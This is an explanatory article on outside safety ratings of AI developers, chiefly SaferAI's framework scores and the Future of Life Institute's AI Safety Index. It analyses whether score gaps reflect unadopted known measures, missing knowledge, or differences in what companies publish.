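# Safety Ratings of AI Developers and the Adoption Gap

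## What the ratings are and what could explain the differences

Safety ratings of AI developers are scores or grades that outside groups give to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for how they handle the dangers of their own models. Some raters call the result a scorecard or an index. The first ratings appeared in 2023. Most come from non-profit organisations and individual researchers, who have no legal power over the companies and usually no inside access. They read what a company publishes, mark it against a list of practices and combine the marks.

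The scores differ widely between companies. Some readers conclude that some companies do not use known safety measures. Others reply that the scores mainly reflect how much each company publishes. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which documents the raters read and how they were produced.

### Frameworks, system cards and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its future models. A developer publishes a system card, also called a model card, with a particular model to report that model's tests and safeguards.

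Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. The developer first names a capability that would make severe harm possible. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, names the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models for that capability. When a model approaches the threshold, the developer has to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run) more closely and restrict what users can do with the model. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer has to stop developing or deploying the model. A pledge to do this is called a pause commitment. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compares the twelve frameworks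 that existed in December 2025. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and the practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), every company without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which asks companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or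 system at all". Four more companies joined later, but several signatories have still not published a framework.

The commitments let a company withhold details of what it does when publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. This matters for reading a rating, because a signatory can leave a measure undisclosed without breaking its commitments. The companies also affirmed a list of what the text calls current best practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection of unreleased weights, incentives for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and public reports on a model's capabilities and limits. Because they affirmed this list in 2024, signatories can hardly claim that they did not know of these measures then.

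Frameworks have since gained some legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office. The American state bills that became law mostly mirror what the industry already did, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep its framework vague, which lowers its rating.

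### Who rates the developers

The earliest rating in the table below is *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), a quick check made just after the British government had recommended 42 safety practices and asked six companies to release their policies. AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025), the work of one person, lists actions that companies could take and scores each company on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, marked every framework on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The broadest rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine,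 which a panel of seven experts graded on 37 indicators. "Indicator" and "criterion" both mean one item on which a rating scores a company.

| Rating | Rater | Years | Companies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid review | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | 2023 | 6 | Policies that companies released at the British government's request |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | 2024–2025 | 7 | Public information about company actions |
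| SaferAI ratings | Stelling and colleagues | 2024–2026 | 12 in the 2025 study | Safety frameworks only; all public documents in 2024 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | 2024–2026 | 7 in July 2025, 9 in July 2026 | Public documents, benchmark results, press reports, a company survey |

Unlike the other ratings, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, scores disclosure itself, so a developer's silence is a fault by definition. The other ratings treat silence as a proxy for something else, and it is an open question what that is.

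### Three explanations of a difference in score

An adoption gap is the shortfall in safety caused by developers not using measures that are already known and available. If this gap is the main explanation for the scores, they should vary widely between developers, and the leaders should rank highest because of particular measures that a competitor could copy.

SaferAI's peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion. For example, on three equally weighted criteria, one company might score 75, 0 and 25, a second 10, 50 and 0, and a third 0, 25 and 25. Their averages are 33, 20 and 17. The best scores on each criterion are 75, 50 and 25, so the peer ceiling is 50. Each company could raise its score to 50 by copying its peers, but going higher would require stronger commitments than any of the three has made.

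A knowledge gap is the shortfall that exists because nobody yet knows a measure that would work (SaferAI calls this an innovation problem). It should keep all developers' scores low and close together, so a developer would gain little by copying the highest-rated one.

The peer ceiling is the best that companies have put in writing, which may be well short of the best that anyone knows how to do. A low ceiling therefore does not necessarily mean that knowledge is missing, since every company may have declined the same known measure. For example, a firm could adopt the nuclear industry's practice of writing down how much risk it will tolerate. If no firm does, the ceiling on that criterion is zero even though the practice is known.

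A documentation difference is a difference in score that comes from what companies publish rather than what they do. If documentation explains the differences in ratings, a company's score should rise when it expands its framework and fall when it trims it, even if its practices stay the same. The Future of Life Institute concedes that because companies control what they disclose, poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor implementation.

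These explanations can all be true of the same table of scores, each on different criteria.

### Which measures count as known

The distinction between an adoption gap and a knowledge gap depends on which measures count as known. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a paper led from Oxford University, offers a way to make this distinction. It goes through each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and classifies 39 unsolved problems by type.

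They attribute eight to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. One of these concerns machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but attackers can bring it back. Twelve are shortcomings in implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. Examples are planning for foreseeable misuse and the internal rules for models that a company uses only in-house. The other nineteen are conflicts with established risk management, where a method used in other industries does not carry over. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do but not how likely or severe the harm would be.

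Two of the scheme's categories fit the present question fairly well. Missing consensus is a knowledge gap, and a failure to implement is an adoption gap. The nineteen conflicts are harder to place. They belong with the knowledge gap to the extent that somebody still has to work out a version of the method that suits AI, since a company cannot adopt a method that does not exist in usable form. Counting all nineteen there puts 27 of the 39 problems in the knowledge gap, but the total deserves little weight, because Ziosi and colleagues describe the list as illustrative and warn that an area with few listed problems may simply be poorly understood.

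Half of the ten planning problems are failures of implementation, compared with none of the seven problems about technical safeguards (those in the training data, the model or the system around it). An adoption gap is therefore more plausible for procedures and governance than for technical safeguards such as defences against users who trick a model into dropping its restrictions. Even the implementation problems often include an open question about incentives, such as how to pay for independent assessment without making the assessor dependent on the company.

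The agreement between these sources calls for some caution, because their shared view of good practice comes partly from one group. Two SaferAI researchers, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, worked on both the Oxford-led paper and the SaferAI study, and Robert Trager, the Oxford-led paper's last-named author, sits on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel.

### Four companies and one measure

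Suppose it is useful for outside experts to test, before each model's release, whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Four imaginary companies differ in whether they have this testing done and whether they claim to in their documents. A rater who reads only the documents gives a company one point if it makes the claim.

| Company | Applies the measure | Publishes that it does | Score |
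|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Birch | Yes | No | 0 |
| Cedar | No | Yes | 1 |
| Dogwood | No | No | 0 |

You can't tell Birch from Dogwood, or Alder from Cedar, by the last column alone. The scores would be the same if all four companies ran the tests or if none did. Birch could raise its score from 0 to 1 by adding a paragraph to its framework, without making any model safer. If Dogwood started testing and told nobody, its models would be safer but its score would stay at 0.

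Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with strong practice and sparse documents, and overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies have been misjudged. The researchers argue that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score is a fair verdict on the framework as written. That is reasonable if the question is whether a company has made the public an adequate promise, but it leaves open what Birch does in practice.

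A company's silence about a safety measure is still some evidence that it doesn't apply it, since a company that pays for a measure would normally want the credit. The strength of this evidence depends on how common disclosure is. Suppose half of all companies apply a measure, and one in ten of those that don't apply it claim to. If 80% of the companies that apply it say so publicly, a silent company has about an 18% chance of applying it (0.10 out of 0.55). If only 30% do, the chance is about 44% (0.35 out of 0.80), only slightly below the 50% we started with. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, for example, so the Future of Life Institute leaves that practice out of its Index.

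More evidence can partly distinguish developers with the same rating. A survey lets Birch report what it does, but Cedar can give the same answers. Tests of model behaviour help where a measure has a detectable effect on the public product. An independent audit, in which an outsider with access to internal evidence examines a company's actual practice, could in principle distinguish all four developers. But Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on studies of early audits, report that the developer often chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to block publication of bad results.

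The ratings themselves affect how many companies end up like Cedar. Public scores reward strong promises, including those a company makes mainly for its reputation. Fines for breaking one's own framework discourage promises a company won't keep, although Cedar could avoid the fines either by starting to test or by softening its wording.

### Unwillingness and competitive pressure

Dogwood might leave a known measure unused for either of two reasons. It may be unwilling, meaning it would not use the measure even if every competitor did. Or it may be under competitive pressure, meaning it would use the measure if the others did but fears falling behind by going first.

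A safety measure brings a company a benefit *b* (fewer accidents, a better reputation, less legal exposure) at a cost *c*, plus a further loss *d* if its rivals do without the measure. An unwilling company has *b* < *c*, while a company under competitive pressure has *c* < *b* < *c* + *d*. A company adopts the measure alone only when *b* exceeds *c* + *d*. Ratings are meant to increase *b*. The Future of Life Institute wants visible, comparable scores to create reputational pressure against the commercial incentive to put profits first. A rule that binds all competitors removes *d*, which is enough to get the company under pressure to adopt the measure, but the unwilling company will comply only if the penalty is large.

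Outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart, as pause commitments show. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. If these statements are sincere, the companies are under competitive pressure. But a company unwilling to pause could say the same thing without giving anything up, since the condition may never be met.

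A company's response to proposed laws is probably the better sign. A company held back only by competition should welcome a rule that would bind its rivals too. Opposing the rule suggests that the company is unwilling to do what it requires, unless the company thinks the rule is a bad one or expects foreign rivals to escape it.

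## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI's study is a good place to start looking for an adoption gap because it splits each company's framework into 65 possible commitments, so a reader can see which competitors have already made each one. But Stelling and colleagues score only the framework, so the objection about documentation applies more strongly to this rating than to the others.

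### How SaferAI turns a framework into a percentage

The study covers the twelve companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit. SaferAI calls five of them frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The others are Amazon, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA, G42, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver and the coding start-up Magic. Six more signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu.ai, had not published a framework and so received no score. The median score is 18%, but it would be 13.5% if those six were counted as zeros.

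The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and others, three of whom also worked on the study. It adapts risk management from nuclear power, aviation and finance to AI. SaferAI groups the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification is about finding out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model has reached that limit.
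- Risk treatment is about the safeguards and the checks that they still work.
- Risk governance is about who decides, who can object and who audits.

Within each dimension SaferAI sets the weights according to its own view of what matters most.

The researchers score each criterion against a checklist, awarding 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means its approach is exemplary. One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company that feels misjudged can point to the exact passage it disputes.

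SaferAI scores firm promises higher than hedged ones, such as "we may consider", because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise merely to consider something. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it would update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to release) through red-teaming and revised threat models. In the next version of its framework, it wrote that the case "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered a score for monitoring. xAI also lost points for hedging several of its promises in 2025.

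### One criterion from checklist to score

One criterion covers how often a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. A reassuring test result goes out of date because developers and users keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, such as by giving it better tools or training it further. For full marks, a framework must commit the company to repeating the tests both at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount, and it must explain the choice of interval.

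Anthropic is the only company to specify both kinds of trigger in the form SaferAI wants, and it gets 100%. Naver gets 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft gets 75% for promising a new evaluation at least every six months, and Magic gets 50% for quarterly tests. Google DeepMind, which replaced a set schedule with "regular" evaluations, gets 10%. OpenAI, Meta and four others get 0%.

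This criterion makes up 25% of the score for monitoring capabilities. That score is 40% of the monitoring half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total. The criterion's overall weight is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 1.25%. Anthropic gains 1.25 points on OpenAI here, more than its overall lead of about one point.

SaferAI's 0% scores depend heavily on the checklist. METR finds a timetable for evaluations in nine of the same twelve policies, including OpenAI's and Meta's, because it counts any concrete statement of when tests must happen, such as before deployment. SaferAI looks for a commitment to keep repeating the tests. Both readings are defensible, but a reader who saw only the 0% could easily conclude that OpenAI had no plan for when to test.

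### The scores

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
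| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension. SaferAI chose an aspirational standard and acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. The absolute scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a company is dangerous. The differences between companies and between dimensions are more informative.

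Small differences in rank are unreliable. Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score; on the average of the other three dimensions, OpenAI leads by 33% to 29%. A one-step change on a single criterion can also reverse the order. Coverage of the main risks in the research literature counts for 5% of the total, and Anthropic scores 50% on it while OpenAI scores 75%. If Anthropic had also scored 75%, its lead would have more than doubled. The one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is just as unreliable, and other raters rank those two in the opposite order.

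The gap between the top two and the rest is less likely to be noise. Much of it comes from specific arrangements that a competitor could copy. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models, and scores 75% on that criterion, where the median is zero. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and advises the leadership. It scores 90% for this committee, and no other company scores above 25%.

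### How the peer ceiling works

A peer ceiling combines the best score any company gets on each criterion. For example, the decision-making part of governance has four equally weighted criteria. Microsoft scores highest on naming who owns each risk (75%), G42 on having a risk committee of managers (90%) and NVIDIA on procedures for incidents (75%). Six companies share the top score on rules for whether to proceed with a model (75%). These four scores average 79%, but the highest score any single company gets for decision-making is G42's 54%.

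Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The next table compares the points a median company could gain by copying its peers with all the points it lacks.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gain from copying | Points missing | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 80 | 69% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 | 79 | 42% |
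| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 | 84 | 37% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 | 83 | 27% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 | 82 | 44% |

Stelling and colleagues tentatively suggest from this pattern that the shortfall in governance looks like an adoption problem, while the shortfall in risk analysis could be an innovation problem. In governance, most of the commitments on their list have already been made by at least one company, and the practices behind them (board risk committees, risk officers, internal audit) have a long history in banking, aviation and nuclear power. In risk analysis, even the best existing commitments add up to little. No company states the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get round them. Methods for doing either well may not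 exist yet.

Risk treatment offers a partial check on this reading because it mixes old problems with new ones. Protecting model weights from theft is largely ordinary computer security, and the ceiling there is 74%. The ceiling is 40% for safeguards against misuse of a deployed model, which have no equally mature precedent. It is 38%, with a median of just 6%, for what SaferAI calls assurance processes, meaning ways to show that a model won't cause harm through its own actions even if it is capable of doing so. These scores are roughly what one would expect if companies could borrow established methods for security but had to invent them for the other two tasks. However, the 74% for security comes entirely from Amazon, which devotes nearly three pages of its framework to details such as encryption standards.

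### Recomputing the ceiling under stricter rules

A ceiling based on the highest of twelve scores tends to be too high, because any score that raters mistakenly set too high can raise it. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 50% on some criterion, and raters have an independent one-in-ten chance of marking each company a step too high. The chance that at least one company gets 75% is then 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The median has no such bias, so the gap between the median and the ceiling is exaggerated.

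It is hard to say how often such mistakes happen. SaferAI's researchers revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so their final agreement doesn't show how much raters working separately would have differed. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed an A-to-F scheme in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, but warned that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that raters might struggle to tell six levels of quality apart. SaferAI uses seven levels, though its narrower criteria probably make each judgment easier.

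SaferAI publishes every criterion's score and weight, so anyone can recompute the ceiling under stricter rules. They could use the second-best score on each criterion, so that no single generous mark can raise the result. If two companies tie for first, that score still counts. They could also leave out G42 or count only the five frontier developers.

| Scores used for the ceiling | Overall | Governance | Analysis and evaluation |
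|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all twelve companies | 54% | 75% | 39% |
| Best of eleven, without G42 | 52% | 70% | 39% |
| Best of the five frontier developers | 48% | 62% | 39% |
| Second-best of all twelve | 40% | 52% | 29% |

The second-best rule is strict because it excludes real practices that only one company has, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that the company consults on changes to its policy. Even so, copying would gain a median company 32 of its 80 missing points in governance (40%), compared with 12 of 83 in risk analysis (14%). The contrast between the two dimensions therefore remains, but the typical company could no longer triple its score by copying. Doubling it is a safer estimate.

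### Known practices that no developer has promised

The ceiling can also be too low, because it misses known practices that none of the twelve companies has promised in full. For example, banks have long had a central risk function, a team that coordinates risk management for the whole firm. NVIDIA has the highest score for this practice, at 50%, and nine of the twelve companies get zero. Half of this criterion's points therefore lie above the ceiling and seem to require innovation, even though AI companies could hire people who have run such teams.

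Some of the criteria with the lowest top scores require hardly any invention. All twelve companies score zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A company could make that promise immediately, in one sentence and without any new scientific result, though it might have commercial reasons not to.

The low scores for finding unknown risks are even harder to attribute to companies not knowing how to do it. SaferAI wants companies to commit to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. The best score is 10%. Yet Anthropic's researchers described such work in 2022, and OpenAI's first framework included a team dedicated to finding new categories of risk. OpenAI later dropped that passage, but it can hardly have been unaware of a measure it had promised, although it may have found that the measure didn't work well.

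Within risk analysis, companies can set a limit on acceptable risk simply by deciding to, but nobody yet has reliable methods for showing that a model stays below it. Two parts of the dimension are mostly matters of decision. One is consulting regulators or the public about the limit and justifying departures from other industries' norms (7% of the dimension's weight, with a ceiling of 5%). The other is promising to stop work if safeguards fall short (13%, with a ceiling of 50%). Together they account for about a fifth of the points above the ceiling in risk analysis. Calling the whole dimension an innovation problem therefore excuses companies too much, though most of it may well be one.

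### What a high score proves

SaferAI's criteria check whether a commitment exists, so a company with a bad process can still score well. It might set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Anthropic gets 75% for promising outside reviews about once a year, although it limits these reviews to whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures reduce risk.

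A company can meet many of the governance criteria by creating a post or a committee and describing it, while the risk analysis criteria often call for numbers and an argument that the numbers are right. Some of the difference between the 75% ceiling for governance and the 39% ceiling for risk analysis may therefore reflect how much easier governance commitments are to write. A framework would also look much the same whether the company's risk officer had real power or was always overruled by the chief executive.

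Promises may also be easier for some companies to make than for others. Companies outside the frontier five have the best scores on 16 of the 65 criteria, eight of which are in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easy because they don't expect to have to act on them soon. For example, a company can easily promise to halt a model at a dangerous level of capability if none of its models is close to that level.

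The second reading fits some commitments better than others. Naver's schedule of tests could become expensive if the company trained much more powerful models. Amazon's encryption is different, because Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and has to keep its customers' data safe anyway. The frontier five alone still have a governance ceiling of 62%, while their median is 16%, slightly lower than the whole group's. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could improve a lot by copying Anthropic and OpenAI, which face much the same pressures. This is the study's strongest support for an adoption gap, at least in what companies are prepared to promise.

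It is less clear how much the ratings reveal about what companies do in practice. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that deal with safety, while version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function". SaferAI marked the company down for this, though the councils may well still meet. SaferAI also gives both Google DeepMind and Meta 0% for encouraging staff to speak up about problems, but a zero can mean that the company put its policy in another document. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, each had either shared details of a whistleblowing policy in a survey or published something close to one, such as an anonymous hotline.

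### G42 and its adviser

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. The study discloses this several times, but it is still a conflict of interest.

SaferAI could also favour its client G42 unintentionally. Raters who advise a company will recommend what they think a good framework contains, and the company will then do well on their checklist. G42 has the only formal risk committee of managers, and it scores 90% for annual external audits. It is the sole leader on three criteria. Without those three, the governance ceiling drops from 75% to 70% and the overall ceiling by about two points, so SaferAI's general argument doesn't depend on G42. But G42's rank might depend on its relationship with SaferAI, because it is only three points ahead of Meta and a rater with no connection to either company could easily have reversed their order.

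The case also shows that drafting help has limits. Even with advice from the test's designers, G42 scored 24% overall, well below the 54% it could have scored by adopting its peers' commitments. G42 probably knew of the stronger options. It may have found them too costly or unsuited to its business, or SaferAI may have had only a small part in the drafting.

### Three rounds of scores

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. It explained in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that a grade above 4 would mean strong risk management and that every company was far from it. TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024) reported the results for six companies. Anthropic came first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI got 0 out of 5. SaferAI based that round on public documents,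 including system cards and research, so companies could earn credit for tests they reported running.

The second round, in July 2025, was based only on the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI now applied 65 criteria and gave 0% for any principle a framework didn't mention. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had fallen since 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place. The scores in the table above come from a revision of the study finished in 2026 and differ from the July 2025 scores by no more than two points.

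The change of scope could have lowered the two leading companies' scores by itself, so the falls do not necessarily mean that the companies had become less careful. A company that had earned credit through its research would lose that credit when only the framework counted. SaferAI narrowed the scope partly because companies differ so much in how much they publish, and counting everything could favour the larger ones.

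Anthropic's early work on open-ended red-teaming illustrates the size of this effect. It earns nothing under the new rules, because the practice doesn't appear in the framework and SaferAI can't tell whether the company still does it. If this one research programme earned Anthropic 50% on the single criterion for open-ended internal red-teaming, the company's total would rise by 1.75 points.

The frameworks also got weaker in places. Anthropic relaxed a security standard that applied to Claude Opus 4 a week before releasing the model, and no longer promised protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It had also removed a more detailed plan for pausing the scaling of its models. Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on whether the rest of the industry adopted them, and dropped a target date and its fixed schedule of tests.

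On SaferAI's scale, though, most such changes are small. A perfect score for test frequency would add 1.1 points to Google DeepMind's rating, and one for incident handling would add 0.8 to Anthropic's. OpenAI's rating did not fall even though the company had cut its safety drills and its search for unknown risks and had added a clause tying its safeguards to what competitors do. Its new framework was stronger in other respects, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that weaker promises explain only part of the pattern.

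Separating the two causes would require scoring the 2024 frameworks on the 2025 criteria. Converting the old grades into percentages wouldn't be enough, because the criteria and the evidence changed along with the scale. Until the old frameworks are rescored, the falls are poor evidence that either company's practice got worse. The same caution applies to improvements. xAI went from 0 out of 5 to 18% after publishing a draft framework in February 2025, and a document can raise a score that much even if nothing else at the company has changed.

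SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By then three of the frontier five had replaced the frameworks behind the percentages given here. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions in April 2026, and Anthropic had also rewritten its policy, giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks still dated from 2025. SaferAI's criterion on pausing carries 3.25% of the total weight, and Anthropic's 50% on it was worth about 1.6 points. Losing those points alone would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI.

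## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

SaferAI rates what companies promise in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index adds evidence of what they do: which tests they ran on their current models, how those models perform on safety benchmarks, and how the companies have treated employees who raised concerns. The case for an adoption gap is stronger if some companies also lag on this evidence because they lack measures that their competitors already use. However, the Index's grades are harder to trace to particular measures, because its reviewers have much more freedom than SaferAI's raters.

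### How reviewers reach a grade

The Future of Life Institute sorts the 37 indicators of its July 2026 edition into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) is about the tests a company ran on its flagship model, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms (9) is about benchmark results, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) follows SaferAI's four dimensions.
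- Existential safety (4) is about plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) is about a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) is about published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reports and the company's stance on regulation.

The Institute's staff collect the evidence. For this edition they used public material available up to 3 June 2026, such as system cards, research papers and press reports. In April they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered it.

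Seven reviewers from universities and non-profits then use a written scale to give each company a letter grade in each domain they know about. In existential safety, for example, a C means a basic strategy with few measurable safeguards, and an F means no credible strategy. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, with an A worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C, its domain score would be 2.43, which is a C+. The published scores show that the Institute rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ even though a B- starts at 2.7.

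The index has no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. Suppose two reviewers read the same evidence and agree that a company's whistleblowing policy deserves a B and its record of following that policy an F. A reviewer who gives the policy 80% of the weight arrives at 2.4, a C+, while one who gives the record 80% arrives at 0.6, an F. The Institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers disagree, and they can't recompute the results under other weights as they can with SaferAI's ratings.

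### The grades in July 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
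| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic has the highest grade, or ties for it, in every domain, although the Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment because of its broader tests. The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta, which overtook xAI in this edition. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart, too close for their order to be meaningful.

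Letter grades can also make small changes in score look bigger than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after December 2025, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the C+ cutoff of 2.3. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a grade by a single step, the overall score falls by about 0.01 (0.3 divided by five reviewers and six domains). Three such changes would have been enough to lower OpenAI's grade to a C.

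The difference in grades between the top and bottom companies is partly a result of how the Future of Life Institute chooses indicators. For the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it picked indicators that highlight differences between companies and left out precautions for which the evidence could not distinguish between them. It used a similar criterion in July 2025. A measure that every company uses is therefore less likely to be included, so the grades probably exaggerate how much companies differ across all their safety work.

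### Four editions since December 2024

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies answering the survey | Top grade | Bottom grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2 | Anthropic, C (2.13) | Meta, F (0.65) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 3 | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) | DeepSeek, F (0.37) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 5 | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Alibaba Cloud, D- (0.98) |
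| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 5 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) |

Anthropic's score rose by half a point between the first two editions and has hardly moved since. The rise came entirely from governance and information sharing, because its other four domains fell slightly on balance. The Institute had rebuilt those two domains between the editions. In 2024 it counted lobbying under transparency, where Anthropic got a D+. In July 2025 it moved lobbying to governance and judged information sharing partly by whether companies publish their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model). Anthropic then got an A- in both domains. Some of the rise may reflect real improvement, but it is impossible to say how much.

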